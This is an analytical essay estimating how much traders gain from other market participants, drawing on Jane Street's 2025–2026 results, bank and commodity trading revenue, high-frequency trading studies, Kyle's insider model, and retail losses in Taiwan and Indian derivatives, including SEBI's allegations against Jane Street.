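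The first Reuters report, *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026), attributed the whole loss to the fund, which can't be right if the stake was worth $10 billion. The Journal linked the other $8 billion to AI-related shares that Jane Street owned directly, and the firm's note to staff also mentioned Asian shares outside the AI sector. Many of these positions had been among its best in the second quarter. Jane Street usually buys put options, which pay out when prices fall, to protect against a crash. They helped less than usual because prices slid over several weeks instead of plunging at once.

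Some of the $15 billion went to other traders. Citadel's flagship hedge fund gained 5.9% in July after buying the discounted shares, according to International Business Times' *Citadel Bought Assets From Collapsed Situational Awareness At a Discount* (2026). Citadel's 2025 results imply capital of around $70 billion, so a 5.9% gain would be about $4 billion, only part of which can have come from this purchase. Much of the rest of Jane Street's loss was a fall in the value of shares that many people owned. Much of the earlier gain had likewise been a rise in their value.

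Jane Street's faster trading seems to have been unaffected. Turner Batty, a partner at the firm, wrote to colleagues that its short-horizon trading "seems more profitable than ever" (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). He had an obvious reason to reassure them, but Hudson River also expected no repeat of Jane Street's losses.

### Removing the market return and private stakes

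Stakes in private companies can produce large gains without any trading. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's private valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)所持Anthropic股份估值飙升至1240亿美元 助推二季度利润首破千亿大关* (2026). An investor with 1% of the company would have gained about $6 billion, ignoring any dilution from new shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is not a trading firm, but it recorded about $77 billion in unrealized gains on its private investments that quarter.

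It makes sense to leave gains on private investments, such as Jane Street's early stake in Anthropic, out of the pool and report them separately. These gains exist only on paper until somebody buys the shares, and a trader needs access to a private funding round to make them, so they are a poor guide to what better forecasts could win in public markets. The case for counting them is that Jane Street's investment took foresight, and whoever could have had those shares instead missed out.

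Bloomberg Law reported that rising valuations of private stakes lifted Jane Street's profits, but the size of these gains in 2025 is unclear. The table below uses guesses of $1 billion, $3 billion and $7 billion to show how much the answer depends on the size of the gains.

As with hedge funds, we also need to subtract what Jane Street's capital would have earned without skill. Particle.news' *Jane Street’s Reclusive Billionaire Comes Into View as Profits Surge, Scrutiny Mounts* puts the firm's trading capital at about $53 billion. The table applies the same returns on Treasury bills and shares to that capital.

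| Jane Street in 2025, in billions of dollars | Small deductions | Middle | Large deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net trading revenue | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Subtract assumed gains on private stakes | −1.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 |
| Subtract return on Treasury bills | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Assumed market exposure | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Subtract extra return from that exposure | 0 | −3.6 | −9.0 |
| **Excess gain** | **36.4** | **30.8** | **21.4** |

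Even the large deductions leave more than half of the revenue. Jane Street made about 75 cents for each dollar of capital in 2025, which is more than ordinary market exposure can explain. By contrast, most of hedge funds' 2025 gains could have come from the market.

Jane Street's regulatory filings don't show its true exposure. They value an option by the shares it covers, which can be many times what the option is worth, and they omit options the firm has sold. A market maker may therefore report hundreds of billions of dollars of options and have almost no net bet. Jane Street's August 2026 filing listed $576 billion of put options, which pay out when prices fall, and $473 billion of call options, which pay out when prices rise. eFinancialCareers took this as a hint that the firm was slightly pessimistic about shares, but the options it had sold could offset the difference.

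Other firms probably need smaller deductions. Rupak Ghose, a former financial analyst, argued in *Trading titans diverge as Jane Street's prop push pays off* that Jane Street's greater reliance on proprietary trading explained its lead over rivals in the second quarter of 2025, when its directional bets paid off. If the rest of the industry needs deductions half as large relative to revenue, the excess gains of all nonbank trading firms in 2025 come to about $97 billion, with a range of $79 billion to $108 billion. The factor of one half is a guess, but removing it would lower the middle figure only to about $89 billion.

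### From revenue to profit

The pool counts revenue before pay and overheads, so it is larger than what the firms' owners keep. Virtu reported total revenue of $1,190 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026). Exchange and brokerage fees, interest and other direct costs of trading reduced this to $718 million, which Virtu calls adjusted net trading income. This figure is comparable with other firms' net trading revenue, and using the $1,190 million instead would overstate Virtu's share of the pool by about two thirds. About $138 million of the $718 million came from executing orders for clients, a service that involves little forecasting.

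After pay, other costs and tax, Virtu had a net income of $285 million, 2.7% less than a year earlier. Its adjusted net trading income, which reflects what it won from its counterparties, rose by 26%. But pay rose by 59%, and the earlier quarter had included a one-off gain from selling a business.

| Firm and quarter | Net trading revenue | Net income | Net income as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
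| Jane Street, second quarter of 2025 | $10.1 billion | $6.9 billion | 68% |
| Jane Street, first quarter of 2026 | $16.1 billion | $10.3 billion | 64% |
| Hudson River Trading, second quarter of 2026 | $11.4 billion | $7.4 billion | 65% |
| Citadel Securities, second quarter of 2026 | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion | 45% |
| Virtu, second quarter of 2026 | $0.72 billion | $0.28 billion | 40% |

Jane Street's 2025 results come from Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul*, and its 2026 results come from Briefs (2026). If the whole industry kept between 40% and 68% of its revenue in 2025, its net income was between $46 billion and $78 billion. The figure is probably not near the top of that range, because all of these quarters were unusually good and some costs don't rise with revenue.

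### Banks

Global investment banks made $260.7 billion from trading in 2025, more than twice as much as the nonbank firms, according to Hedgeweek. This was 13% more than in 2024, which implies about $231 billion in 2024. Banks made just under $132 billion that year, or 57% of their trading revenue, from market making, where they compete most directly with nonbank firms (Coalition Greenwich, 2025). If market-making revenue also grew by 13%, it reached about $149 billion in 2025. It may have grown more slowly, since nonbank firms were gaining ground in shares and exchange-traded funds.

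Figures for 2026 are less complete. Jane Street made $16.1 billion from trading in the first quarter, more than any Wall Street bank, so that figure is an upper limit for each bank's trading revenue that quarter. JPMorgan Chase, the largest of the banks, averaged about $9 billion a quarter in 2025.

Headlines about Jane Street beating JPMorgan in trading revenue compare very different businesses. Jane Street's revenue includes gains on a stake in Anthropic, while a bank's trading revenue includes a lot of income from lending to traders and providing services to companies.

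A German manufacturer that expects to receive $100 million in six months may want to fix the exchange rate now. If its bank quotes a rate 0.2% worse than the market's, then removes its own currency risk within minutes by trading with others, the bank makes about $200,000 whether the dollar rises or falls. Some of that pays for the work and some for the risk that the manufacturer goes bankrupt before the contract ends. A firm that could forecast the dollar perfectly would not get this business unless the manufacturer was willing to deal with it.

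Prime brokerage, the business of lending cash and shares to hedge funds and handling their trades, depends even less on forecasts. A bank that borrows $1 billion at 4.5% and lends it to a fund at 5% earns $5 million a year. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America lent to the hedge fund Situational Awareness in this way. They could do so without forecasting the price of AI shares, as long as they held enough collateral to get their money back.

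Nonbank trading firms also borrow from banks and buy complex derivatives from them for hedging, so part of the banks' revenue is a cost that other winning traders have already paid out of their gains. Coalition Greenwich says nonbank firms find it hard to enter prime brokerage, financing and custom-built products because these require large amounts of capital and a worldwide organization. These businesses presumably account for most of the roughly $112 billion that banks made outside market making in 2025.

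The $149 billion from market making is harder to divide. Rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis restrict banks' bets with their own money, but a bank that makes markets still has to decide which bonds or currencies to hold and for how long. Kalra considers positioning and risk management decisive for dealers in volatile markets, so some of this revenue comes from good judgment about prices.

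Most market-making revenue probably doesn't come from speed and accurate pricing. Nonbank firms have been expanding since the 1990s and have better technology than banks in many markets, yet they made only 16% of the two groups' combined market-making revenue in 2024. Their share should be much higher if speed and accurate pricing were all that mattered. Banks have kept the rest partly because clients also want credit, advice and someone who will take a very large position off their hands.

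The pool as defined here includes all spreads that market makers earn, so the banks' share is at most $149 billion. If half of that pays for credit, client relationships and the use of the bank's capital, about $75 billion remains. The half is an assumption, and the range of $75 billion to $150 billion is wide because the published data contain little detail.

### Commodity trading houses

Companies such as Vitol, Trafigura and Glencore buy oil, gas, metals and grain where they are plentiful and sell them where they are scarce. The consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated the industry's gross margin, or sales minus the cost of the goods, at a little over $100 billion for 2023, down from nearly $150 billion in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy supplies.

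Company accounts suggest the decline continued. Trafigura's net profit fell from $7.4 billion in its 2023 financial year to $2.8 billion in 2024. Operating profit at Glencore's trading arm fell from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $3.5 billion in 2023 and $3.2 billion in 2024. If 2025 resembled 2024, the industry's gross margin was perhaps $70 billion to $100 billion, though this estimate extrapolates from older figures.

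Much of this money comes from owning or renting ships and storage tanks. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel today, while a contract to deliver it in six months sells for $74. A trading house buys 2 million barrels, about as much as a very large tanker carries, and sells the same amount for delivery in six months. Storage, insurance and interest cost $3 a barrel. The house makes $1 a barrel, or $2 million, even if the oil price changes, so it doesn't need to forecast the price. To make this trade, it needs somewhere to store the oil and $140 million to buy it.

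Moving a barrel of oil from Texas, where it is worth $70, to Rotterdam, where it is worth $75, also creates $2 of value if shipping costs $3. The producer, the refinery and the trading house can all gain, so the trading house's profit doesn't come from another trader's loss and should be left out of the pool.

Trading houses also profit from information. A company that loads cargoes at a port may learn of a drop in exports weeks before official statistics show it, and can buy oil futures from people who don't know yet. Trading on private information like this is often illegal in the stock market, but commodity rules generally allow a company to trade on what it learns from its own business.

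Company accounts don't separate the gains from better information, because a profit on a cargo and a profit on a related bet can appear in the same line. If between a quarter and a half of the commodity houses' gross margin comes from better information, these gains are about $20 billion to $50 billion a year. They still depend on physical operations, since the houses learn much from their own ships, terminals and contracts. A newcomer with excellent forecasts could study satellite images and ship-tracking data, but it would not see the houses' contracts.

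## Measuring short-term trading profits from exchange records

Researchers can measure trading profits from exchange records instead of relying on the figures companies choose to disclose. Exchanges log the orders they receive, so a researcher can replay a year of trading and calculate what traders made or could have made. The method suits high-frequency trading, in which firms use automated systems, often hold positions for seconds or less, and compete partly on speed.

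### A trader who can see the future

Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010), in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, calculated the most that a fast trader with perfect forecasts could have made from US stocks in 2008. They simulated an "omniscient trader" who knew every future price but had to follow these rules:

- The trader could use only market orders, which trade at once against the best offers available. Buying meant paying the ask and selling meant accepting the bid, with worse prices for larger orders.
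- The trader had to close each position after a fixed time, again with a market order. The simulation covered nine holding periods, from ten milliseconds (a hundredth of a second) to ten seconds.
- At each moment the trader made the single most profitable trade, or none if every trade would lose money.

Without the time limit, the best strategy would have been to buy a stock that later rose and hold it for years, which doesn't depend on speed. The restriction to market orders leaves out market making. Kearns and his co-authors thought this omission was reasonable because the public controversy was about fast firms taking other people's offers, and a market maker only adds offers.

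The exchange records covered every order, cancellation and trade on Nasdaq in 2008, but the study analyzed only 19 heavily traded stocks, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, because the computation was so heavy. With a ten-second holding period, the omniscient trader made $3.4 billion from these stocks over the year. With a one-second holding period it made about $120 million, and with ten milliseconds it made $62,000.

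### Why perfect foresight cannot cover the spread

A trader who buys at the ask and later sells at the bid gives up half the spread each time. If the midpoint is the price halfway between bid and ask, then for a purchase:

profit per share = rise in the midpoint − ½ × (spread when buying + spread when selling)

Suppose a share has a bid of $24.06 and an ask of $24.07, and a trader who knows that the price is about to rise buys at $24.07. If both quotes rise by one cent, the trader can sell at the new bid of $24.07, for no profit. The quotes must rise by two cents for the trader to make a profit of one cent per share.

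Prices move less over shorter holding periods, but the spread stays the same. In a simple model where each price change is independent of the last, the typical movement grows with the square root of time. A share that typically moves two cents in ten seconds would move about 0.06 cents in ten milliseconds, a period a thousand times shorter. That is far too little to cover a one-cent spread, so in the great majority of ten-millisecond intervals the omniscient trader did best by not trading.

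*The Omniscient, yet Lazy, Investor* (2025) reaches a similar result in theory. Its all-knowing investor pays a cost for every trade, and profit rises with trading frequency up to a point, then falls.

Traders without foresight do much worse. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) reports live-market tests of several well-known fast strategies, all of which were "highly unprofitable in practice". Exchange fees were a large part of the reason, since the spread was so small. A more sophisticated strategy appeared to make money, but it offered few chances to trade.

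### From 19 stocks to 6,279

The same 19 stocks also traded on other exchanges, sometimes at better prices. To allow for this, Kearns and his co-authors used a second data set with the best quotes on every US exchange. A simplified version of the omniscient trader made 2.1 times as much on average when it could trade on any exchange, which raised the ten-second profit on the 19 stocks to about $7.3 billion.

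They then looked for a way to predict the profit on any stock without running the simulation. A curve based only on the number of times a stock's best quote changed during the year accounted for about 97% of the variation in profit among the 19 stocks. They applied this curve to 6,279 US stocks to get upper bounds for the whole market.

| Holding period | 19 stocks, Nasdaq only | 6,279 stocks, all US exchanges |
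|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | $3.4 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Ten milliseconds | $62,000 | $21 million |

The ten-second figure of $21.3 billion is the more reliable of the two because profits were concentrated in the most heavily traded stocks, and the 19 in the sample account for about a third of the total. The $21 million is more than 300 times what the full simulation found at ten milliseconds, so nearly all of it is extrapolation. Brief price differences between exchanges may explain some of the jump.

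### What the bound exaggerates and what it omits

The simulation exaggerates profits in several ways besides assuming perfect forecasts. The omniscient trader reacts instantly, always picks the best order size, pays no fees and never moves the price. It can also take the same offer repeatedly, because the simulation restores the order book after each trade.

This last assumption inflates the ten-second bound the most, because it lets the trader profit from the same price change many times. Suppose a share price jumps at noon. With a ten-second holding period, every purchase in the ten seconds before noon profits from the jump. The simulation allows a new purchase every ten milliseconds if anything about the best quotes has changed, so the trader could exploit the jump up to 1,000 times. With a ten-millisecond holding period, the trader could do so only about once. This repeated counting explains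 part of the steep fall in profits at shorter periods.

Fees would also have taken much of the profit. The trader had to buy and sell 195 billion shares to make its $3.4 billion, a gain of 1.7 cents a share. Kearns and his co-authors assumed a fee of 0.6 cents each way, which comes to $2.3 billion, or two thirds of the profit. That estimate is probably too high, because an omniscient trader would skip any trade that didn't cover its fee, and the fastest firms paid less. Brogaard's *High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Market Quality* (2010) gives Nasdaq's charge for market orders as 0.25 cents a share, which would have cost the trader about $1 billion.

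Kearns and colleagues believed that catching even 10% of the profitable opportunities would be extremely difficult. A trader who managed it would have made at most $2.1 billion in 2008.

A fast firm could earn more than the bound, which excludes market making, futures, options, exchange-traded funds, markets outside the United States and any position held for more than ten seconds. It also rules out buying with a market order and then waiting to sell at the ask, which would save half the spread on the sale. Allowing the trader to close a position at the best moment within the holding period raised profits by less than 50%.

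### What fast firms earned at the time

Brogaard measured the profits that high-frequency traders actually made. Nasdaq gave him records of trades in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009, labeled to show whether each side was one of 26 firms that Nasdaq considered high-frequency traders. He subtracted what the firms spent on shares each day from what they received for selling shares, and valued any shares left over at the day's average price. The 26 firms together made about $298,000 a day, or 0.72 cents for every $100 they traded with others.

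Scaled up to all US stocks, this came to $2.8 billion a year before costs, and about $2.4 billion after exchange fees. The figure covers both market making and market orders. Its main weakness is that Brogaard had only the firms' Nasdaq trades, and Nasdaq handled just 20% to 30% of trading. If a firm bought on Nasdaq and sold at a better price elsewhere, his records don't include the profit.

Kearns and his co-authors collected the estimates then in circulation, most of which were much higher. The consultancy Tabb Group put high-frequency profits at $21 billion or more in 2009, though another of its reports that year gave a figure of $8.5 billion. Donefer had suggested $15 billion to $25 billion in 2008. Arnuk and Saluzzi, critics of the industry, estimated $1.5 billion to $3 billion for strategies using market orders. Goldman Sachs told clients that high-frequency trading brought in less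 than 1% of its revenue, which would be at most about $0.5 billion.

Tabb's estimates kept falling. *How high-frequency trading hit a speed bump* (Meyer, Bullock and Rennison) reports that by January 2018 Tabb put the industry's 2009 revenue from US stocks at $7.2 billion and expected the 2017 total to be below $1 billion. The earlier $21 billion looks far too high for US stocks. It would mean that real firms made about as much as a trader who could see ten seconds ahead, although they also earned money from making markets.

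The decline after 2009 came from unusually calm markets, weak trading volume and higher exchange charges for data, and had little to do with technology getting worse. An investment banker at Rosenblatt Securities called volume and volatility the industry's "raw materials".

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related shares and funds stay at their old prices for a tiny fraction of a second. Fast traders rush to buy at those prices, while the firms that posted the offers rush to cancel them. Because everyone has the same information, whoever is fastest wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency means the delay between sending a message and its arrival.

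If five firms try to buy the same 1,000 shares and one gets them all, normal order book data show only the firm that succeeded. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified the unsuccessful firms from the exchange's error messages. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain all messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included replies that an order had expired unfilled or that a request to cancel had arrived too late.

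The study counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and at least one succeeded while another failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The longest gap allowed was typically about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

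An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Chance would have produced fewer than four pairs of messages as close together as those in a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races took up less than a twentieth of a second per share each day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

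Winning a race was worth about £2, calculated by comparing the price the winner got with the midpoint ten seconds later. A race more profitable than 90% of the others was worth only about £7, and roughly a fifth of races showed a loss after one second.

Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses, so even the leading firms routinely lost. They took about 80% of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42% of them, so much of the money came from slower participants. But almost a third of race volume was the six firms trading with one another, and those gains and losses cancel out within the group.

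The step from £2 a race to a worldwide total is simple arithmetic:

- 71,500 races a day × £1.85 = about £132,000 a day on the London exchange
- £132,000 ÷ the value of shares traded = 0.42 basis points, or 42 pence for every £10,000
- 0.42 basis points × all UK share trading = about £60 million a year
- 0.42 basis points × share trading on the world's exchanges in 2018 = $4.8 billion

The result depends heavily on what counts as "at the same time". The worldwide total would be $2.3 billion if the messages had to arrive within 50 microseconds of each other, and $8.4 billion if the window were three milliseconds. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets busy and volatile, Aquilina and colleagues estimated $6.5 billion to $7.0 billion, with a wider range of $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion.

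That range doesn't include the uncertainty from applying London's rate to the whole world. US share trading is split between 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, which creates more chances for prices to get out of line. The count also misses races in which the losers could see they were too late and sent no order. But some trading volume comes from opening and closing auctions, which leave less room for races because they collect orders and match them together. The total covers only shares, although futures, bonds and currencies have many similar links. An earlier study by Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that one recurring trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

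### Ten milliseconds or ten seconds

The London races seem to contradict the omniscient trader study. Firms won the races by microseconds and earned 0.42 basis points on all trading, but the study found that perfect foresight over ten milliseconds was worth only a hundredth as much.

| Source of gain | Market and period | Gain per $10,000 of all trading |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient trader, ten seconds | US, 2008 | $4.10 |
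| Omniscient trader, ten milliseconds | US, 2008 | $0.004 |
| 26 high-frequency firms, scaled up | US, 2008–2009 | $0.43 |
| Latency races | UK, 2015 | $0.42 |

The omniscient trader had to close its position after ten milliseconds and pay the spread a second time. A race winner can buy in a few microseconds, hold the shares for ten seconds or more, and then sell them by posting its own offer, which avoids paying the spread again. In the FTSE 100, the average race was worth £0.40 after one millisecond, £1.14 after ten milliseconds and £1.95 after ten seconds. So the $21 million bound applies to profits from very quick round trips, not to everything a trader can earn from speed.

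The last two rows nearly match partly by coincidence, because Brogaard's figure includes every kind of trading by those firms, while the London figure includes only races. But both are about a tenth of what an omniscient trader could have made in ten seconds, which fits the guess that nobody could exploit much more than 10% of the opportunities.

### Newer records

Few researchers have obtained data as complete as London's. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found bursts of orders reaching the Chicago futures exchange within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the study could not confirm this because the public data feed leaves out failed attempts. *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) used records that identified both sides of every trade, but only for five stocks in one week of 2010.

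Cryptocurrency markets are easier to study because blockchains publish every trade made on them. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) examined traders who exploit price differences between conventional crypto exchanges and automated exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain. It estimated that 19 of these traders took $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades, or about $32 a trade. The estimate involved some guesswork because only the blockchain half of each trade was visible. Three traders took about three quarters of the money, an even higher concentration than in London.

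Competition also seems to shrink these profits over time. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied arbitrage within two large crypto exchanges, Binance and Kraken, and found that the profit per opportunity had fallen. For one common type of arbitrage on Binance, the usual gap between the first and second trades had dropped from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10.

### Scaling the 2008 bound to 2025

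None of these studies updates the omniscient trader's $21.3 billion. We can update it roughly by assuming that the possible profit grows in proportion to the value of shares traded. Kearns and his co-authors put US trading at about $52 trillion in 2008. FINRA (2026), the body that oversees American brokers, reported an average of $828 billion a day for 2025.

- $828 billion × 250 trading days = $207 trillion
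- $207 trillion ÷ $52 trillion = about 4
- 4 × $21.3 billion = about $85 billion

Multiplying the ten-millisecond bound in the same way gives about $84 million. A real trader who could catch 10% of the ten-second opportunities would make $8.5 billion.

Volatility could change these numbers a lot. Prices were unusually volatile in 2008, and the omniscient trader made more than twice as much in October, at the height of the financial crisis, as in an average month. A preliminary run on 2009 data suggested profits about half as large as in 2008, so using 2009 as the base year could halve the estimate before any adjustment for volume.

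The two volume figures may not cover the same trading either. FINRA's figure includes exchange-traded funds, which the 2008 bound excludes, and off-exchange trades, many of which a fast trader could not have reached. Brogaard's calculations imply about $65 trillion of US trading a year in 2008 and 2009. Using that figure as the starting point would lower the scaled bound to about $67 billion. Part of the growth since then comes from higher share prices, which raise the dollar value of trading without creating new opportunities to trade.

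At the London rate of 0.42 basis points, race profits in US stocks would be $8.7 billion in 2025, with a range of about $4 billion to $15 billion. The estimate is probably too high, because brokers and market makers fill many small investors' orders privately, and those trades involve no races.

### Why trading firms report so much more

Nonbank trading firms had revenue of $114.4 billion in 2025, more than the scaled bound for a trader with perfect ten-second foresight. Both figures can be correct, because the firms now do much more than trade US shares quickly with market orders. About $30 billion of their revenue came from market making, which the bound excludes, and some came from investments in private companies.

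Derivatives are another large source of trading profits. India's market regulator can see the results of every type of trader in the country's stock futures and options. In the year to March 2024, firms trading with their own money made 330 billion rupees before costs, and foreign investors made 280 billion, according to Outlook Business' *F&O Frenzy*. Together they made about $7.3 billion, at least 96% of it through algorithmic trading. That is more than the central estimate for races in all the world's stock markets, although algorithmic trading need not be especially fast. Two years later, foreign investors' profits had fallen by about half, to 139 billion rupees, according to Business Today's *Proprietary traders' derivatives profits fall in FY26, says Sebi study*.

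The firms also hold positions for much longer than the studies assume. Hudson River Trading began in high-frequency trading, but its average holding time is now five minutes and it keeps a quarter of its positions overnight, as Ghose reported. Bloomberg Law's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025) reported that the firm increasingly holds positions for days and even weeks.

Five minutes is thirty times the longest holding period in the omniscient trader study, which is ten seconds. By the square-root rule, a share that typically moves two cents in ten seconds typically moves about eleven cents in five minutes. The spread is still one cent, so a correct forecast earns ten cents a share instead of one. But a five-minute forecast is much harder to make, since more can happen in that time to prove it wrong.

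## Checking the winners' gains against the losers' losses

Traders' excess gains come from other investors' shortfalls, so adding up those shortfalls gives a second estimate of the pool. The shortfalls also limit how much the winners can make, because even a trader with perfect forecasts needs somebody to trade with at the wrong price.

### What perfect knowledge is worth

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much a perfectly informed trader can win. His simplest model is a single auction of one company's shares, with three kinds of participant:

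- An insider knows exactly what the share is worth. Everyone else knows only the expected value and the typical error, or standard deviation, which we can call σᵥ.
- Noise traders place orders that have nothing to do with the value. Their purchases minus their sales average zero, with a standard deviation of σᵤ shares.
- Market makers see only the combined order and can't tell who sent which part. They compete so hard with each other that they expect to break even.

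The insider's profit follows in five steps:

1. Market makers raise the price when the combined order is to buy, because the insider may be behind it. Suppose they raise it by λ dollars for each share of net buying.
2. If the share is worth d dollars more than expected and the insider buys x shares, those purchases raise the price by λx. The expected profit is x(d − λx).
3. That profit is largest when x = d/2λ, which means the insider stops buying when the purchases have closed half the gap between price and value. The profit is then d²/4λ. The average of d² is σᵥ², so the average profit is σᵥ²/4λ.
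4. Noise traders also move the price against themselves. On a net order of u shares they lose λu², which averages λσᵤ².
5. Market makers break even, so the insider's gain equals the noise traders' loss. Setting σᵥ²/4λ equal to λσᵤ² gives λ = σᵥ/2σᵤ, and the insider's expected profit is **½ × σᵥ × σᵤ**.

Suppose the value is uncertain by $2 and the net noise order is typically 100,000 shares. The insider expects to make ½ × $2 × 100,000 = $100,000. Every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by one cent. If the share is worth $2 more than expected, the insider buys 100,000 shares, which pushes the price up by $1 and leaves a profit of $1 per share. Buying 200,000 shares would push the price up by the full $2 and leave no profit, so more capital would not help.

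The insider's profit depends on the noise traders' imbalance, which can be far smaller than their volume. If 10,000 people each buy or sell 1,000 shares at random, they trade 10 million shares, but their purchases and sales mostly cancel, leaving a typical imbalance of only 100,000 shares. The insider's $100,000 profit is then one cent per share of noise trading. With four times as many people, the typical imbalance and the profit would only double. Trading against a crowd is much more profitable when they all buy the same share at once.

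In some markets, the insider's profit can exceed the amount given by the formula. When Kyle let the insider trade gradually, in a continuous series of auctions, the expected profit doubled. Competition between insiders reduces the total. If ten insiders all knew the value in the single auction, they would make about $57,000 between them. The profit also depends on noise traders knowing nothing. *Insider trading with partially informed traders* (Aase, Bjuland and Øksendal, 2011) showed that the insider's profit falls to zero as noise traders' orders become better matched to the true value.

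Nobody can observe σᵥ and σᵤ for every asset, so Kyle's formula doesn't give a worldwide total. For that we need records of what people have lost.

### Every trade in Taiwan

The most complete record of this kind comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange gave researchers every investor's trades from 1995 to 1999. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) found that trading lowered individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year. Their losses equaled 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP, or 2.8% of all personal income.

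Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year after commissions and transaction taxes, according to CXO Advisory's *Individuals => Institutions*. UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market* reported that about half of the institutions' profits went to foreign institutions.

Much less than 2.2% of GDP went to winning traders, because brokers and the government took about two thirds of what individuals lost. The paper's breakdown of the loss looks like this:

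| Where individuals' losses came from | Share of loss | Points of return a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling the wrong shares | 27% | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| Bad timing of moves in and out of the market | 7% | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Commissions | 32% | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| Transaction taxes | 34% | 1.3 | 0.7% |

Only the first two rows could belong in the pool. A person who pays $10 in tax on a trade is $10 poorer, but no trader has won the money, and a better forecaster couldn't have won it either.

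Nearly all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, where the trader pays the spread to trade at once. Institutions profited both from aggressive orders and from orders they posted and waited for others to fill.

Taiwan was an extreme case. Individuals did about 90% of the trading, and shares changed hands roughly three times a year on average, about three times as often as on the New York Stock Exchange.

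### Who wins and loses in Indian derivatives

India's data are newer and cover derivatives, where gains and losses must match. TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026) reprints a summary of results for the year to March 2026 from the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). The dollar figures below assume 88 rupees to the dollar.

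| Type of trader | Gain or loss before costs, in billions of rupees | In billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −720 | −8.2 |
| Firms trading their own money | +440 | +5.0 |
| Foreign investors | +140 | +1.6 |
| Companies | +80 | +0.9 |
| Mutual funds | +30 | +0.3 |
| Partnerships | +30 | +0.3 |

The rupee figures sum to zero, and individuals are the only group that lost. Some of the $8.2 billion may have come from hedging rather than forecasting. A mutual fund that owns shares and sells futures as a hedge records a derivatives gain when the market falls, but it loses a similar amount on the shares.

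Individuals also paid about 249 billion rupees ($2.8 billion) in brokerage, exchange fees and taxes. Outlook Money reported that these costs turned nearly 440,000 traders' gains into losses. Costs made up roughly a quarter of what individuals lost, compared with two thirds in Taiwan. SEBI puts the net loss after costs at 917 billion rupees, about 5% less than the sum of the trading loss and the costs. The gap may exist because SEBI's study of individuals relied on data from the 15 largest brokers.

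Nearly 97% of the individuals mainly bought options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until an expiry date. Like a lottery ticket, a cheap option about to expire usually ends up worthless but occasionally pays many times its cost. About 59% of index option trading was in contracts expiring the same day. The few who mainly sold options were the only group of individuals whose typical member made money.

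Experience didn't help much either. About 87.7% of individuals lost money over the year, and among those who kept trading after losing two years in a row, around 90% lost again. Many of them are gamblers in Harris's terms.

The amount individuals lose can still change quickly. Their net losses rose from 748 billion rupees in the year to March 2024 to 1,118 billion a year later, then fell by 18%. *Net losses of individual traders in F&O widened in FY25* (Tiwari, 2025) gives 1,056 billion for the year to March 2025, a figure SEBI later revised upward. SEBI had tightened the rules on index options in late 2024 to discourage excessive trading, and the number of individuals trading fell by about a fifth, from 9.8 million to 7.9 million.

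SEBI attributes 99% of the profits of proprietary firms and foreign investors to "algo entities", a category that includes any firm that made at least one trade with an algorithmic order during the year. The figure is therefore poor evidence that speed or automation produced the profits.

### The order against Jane Street

Jane Street's share of these winnings is public because SEBI accused the firm of manipulation. Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made 365 billion rupees (about $4.3 billion) in India, according to SEBI's order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). It made 433 billion rupees on index options and lost money on shares and futures.

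Before costs, individuals lost roughly 1,590 billion rupees on derivatives in the two years to March 2025. Jane Street's profits over a slightly longer period equaled nearly a quarter of that sum, though some of those profits may have come from other professionals.

SEBI's case concerns a small part of these profits. SEBI alleges that Jane Street made 48.4 billion rupees unlawfully on 21 days, mostly from options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. On 17 January 2024, trading in these options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares, measured by equivalent exposure. A trader who could move the share prices a little might therefore gain far more on options than the share trades cost.

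According to SEBI, on 15 of the days Jane Street traded bank shares and futures heavily enough to move the index, built much larger positions in options, and then reversed the first trades. It lost 2 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 39 billion on the options. On the other six days, SEBI alleges, it traded heavily near the close to influence the price at which options expired.

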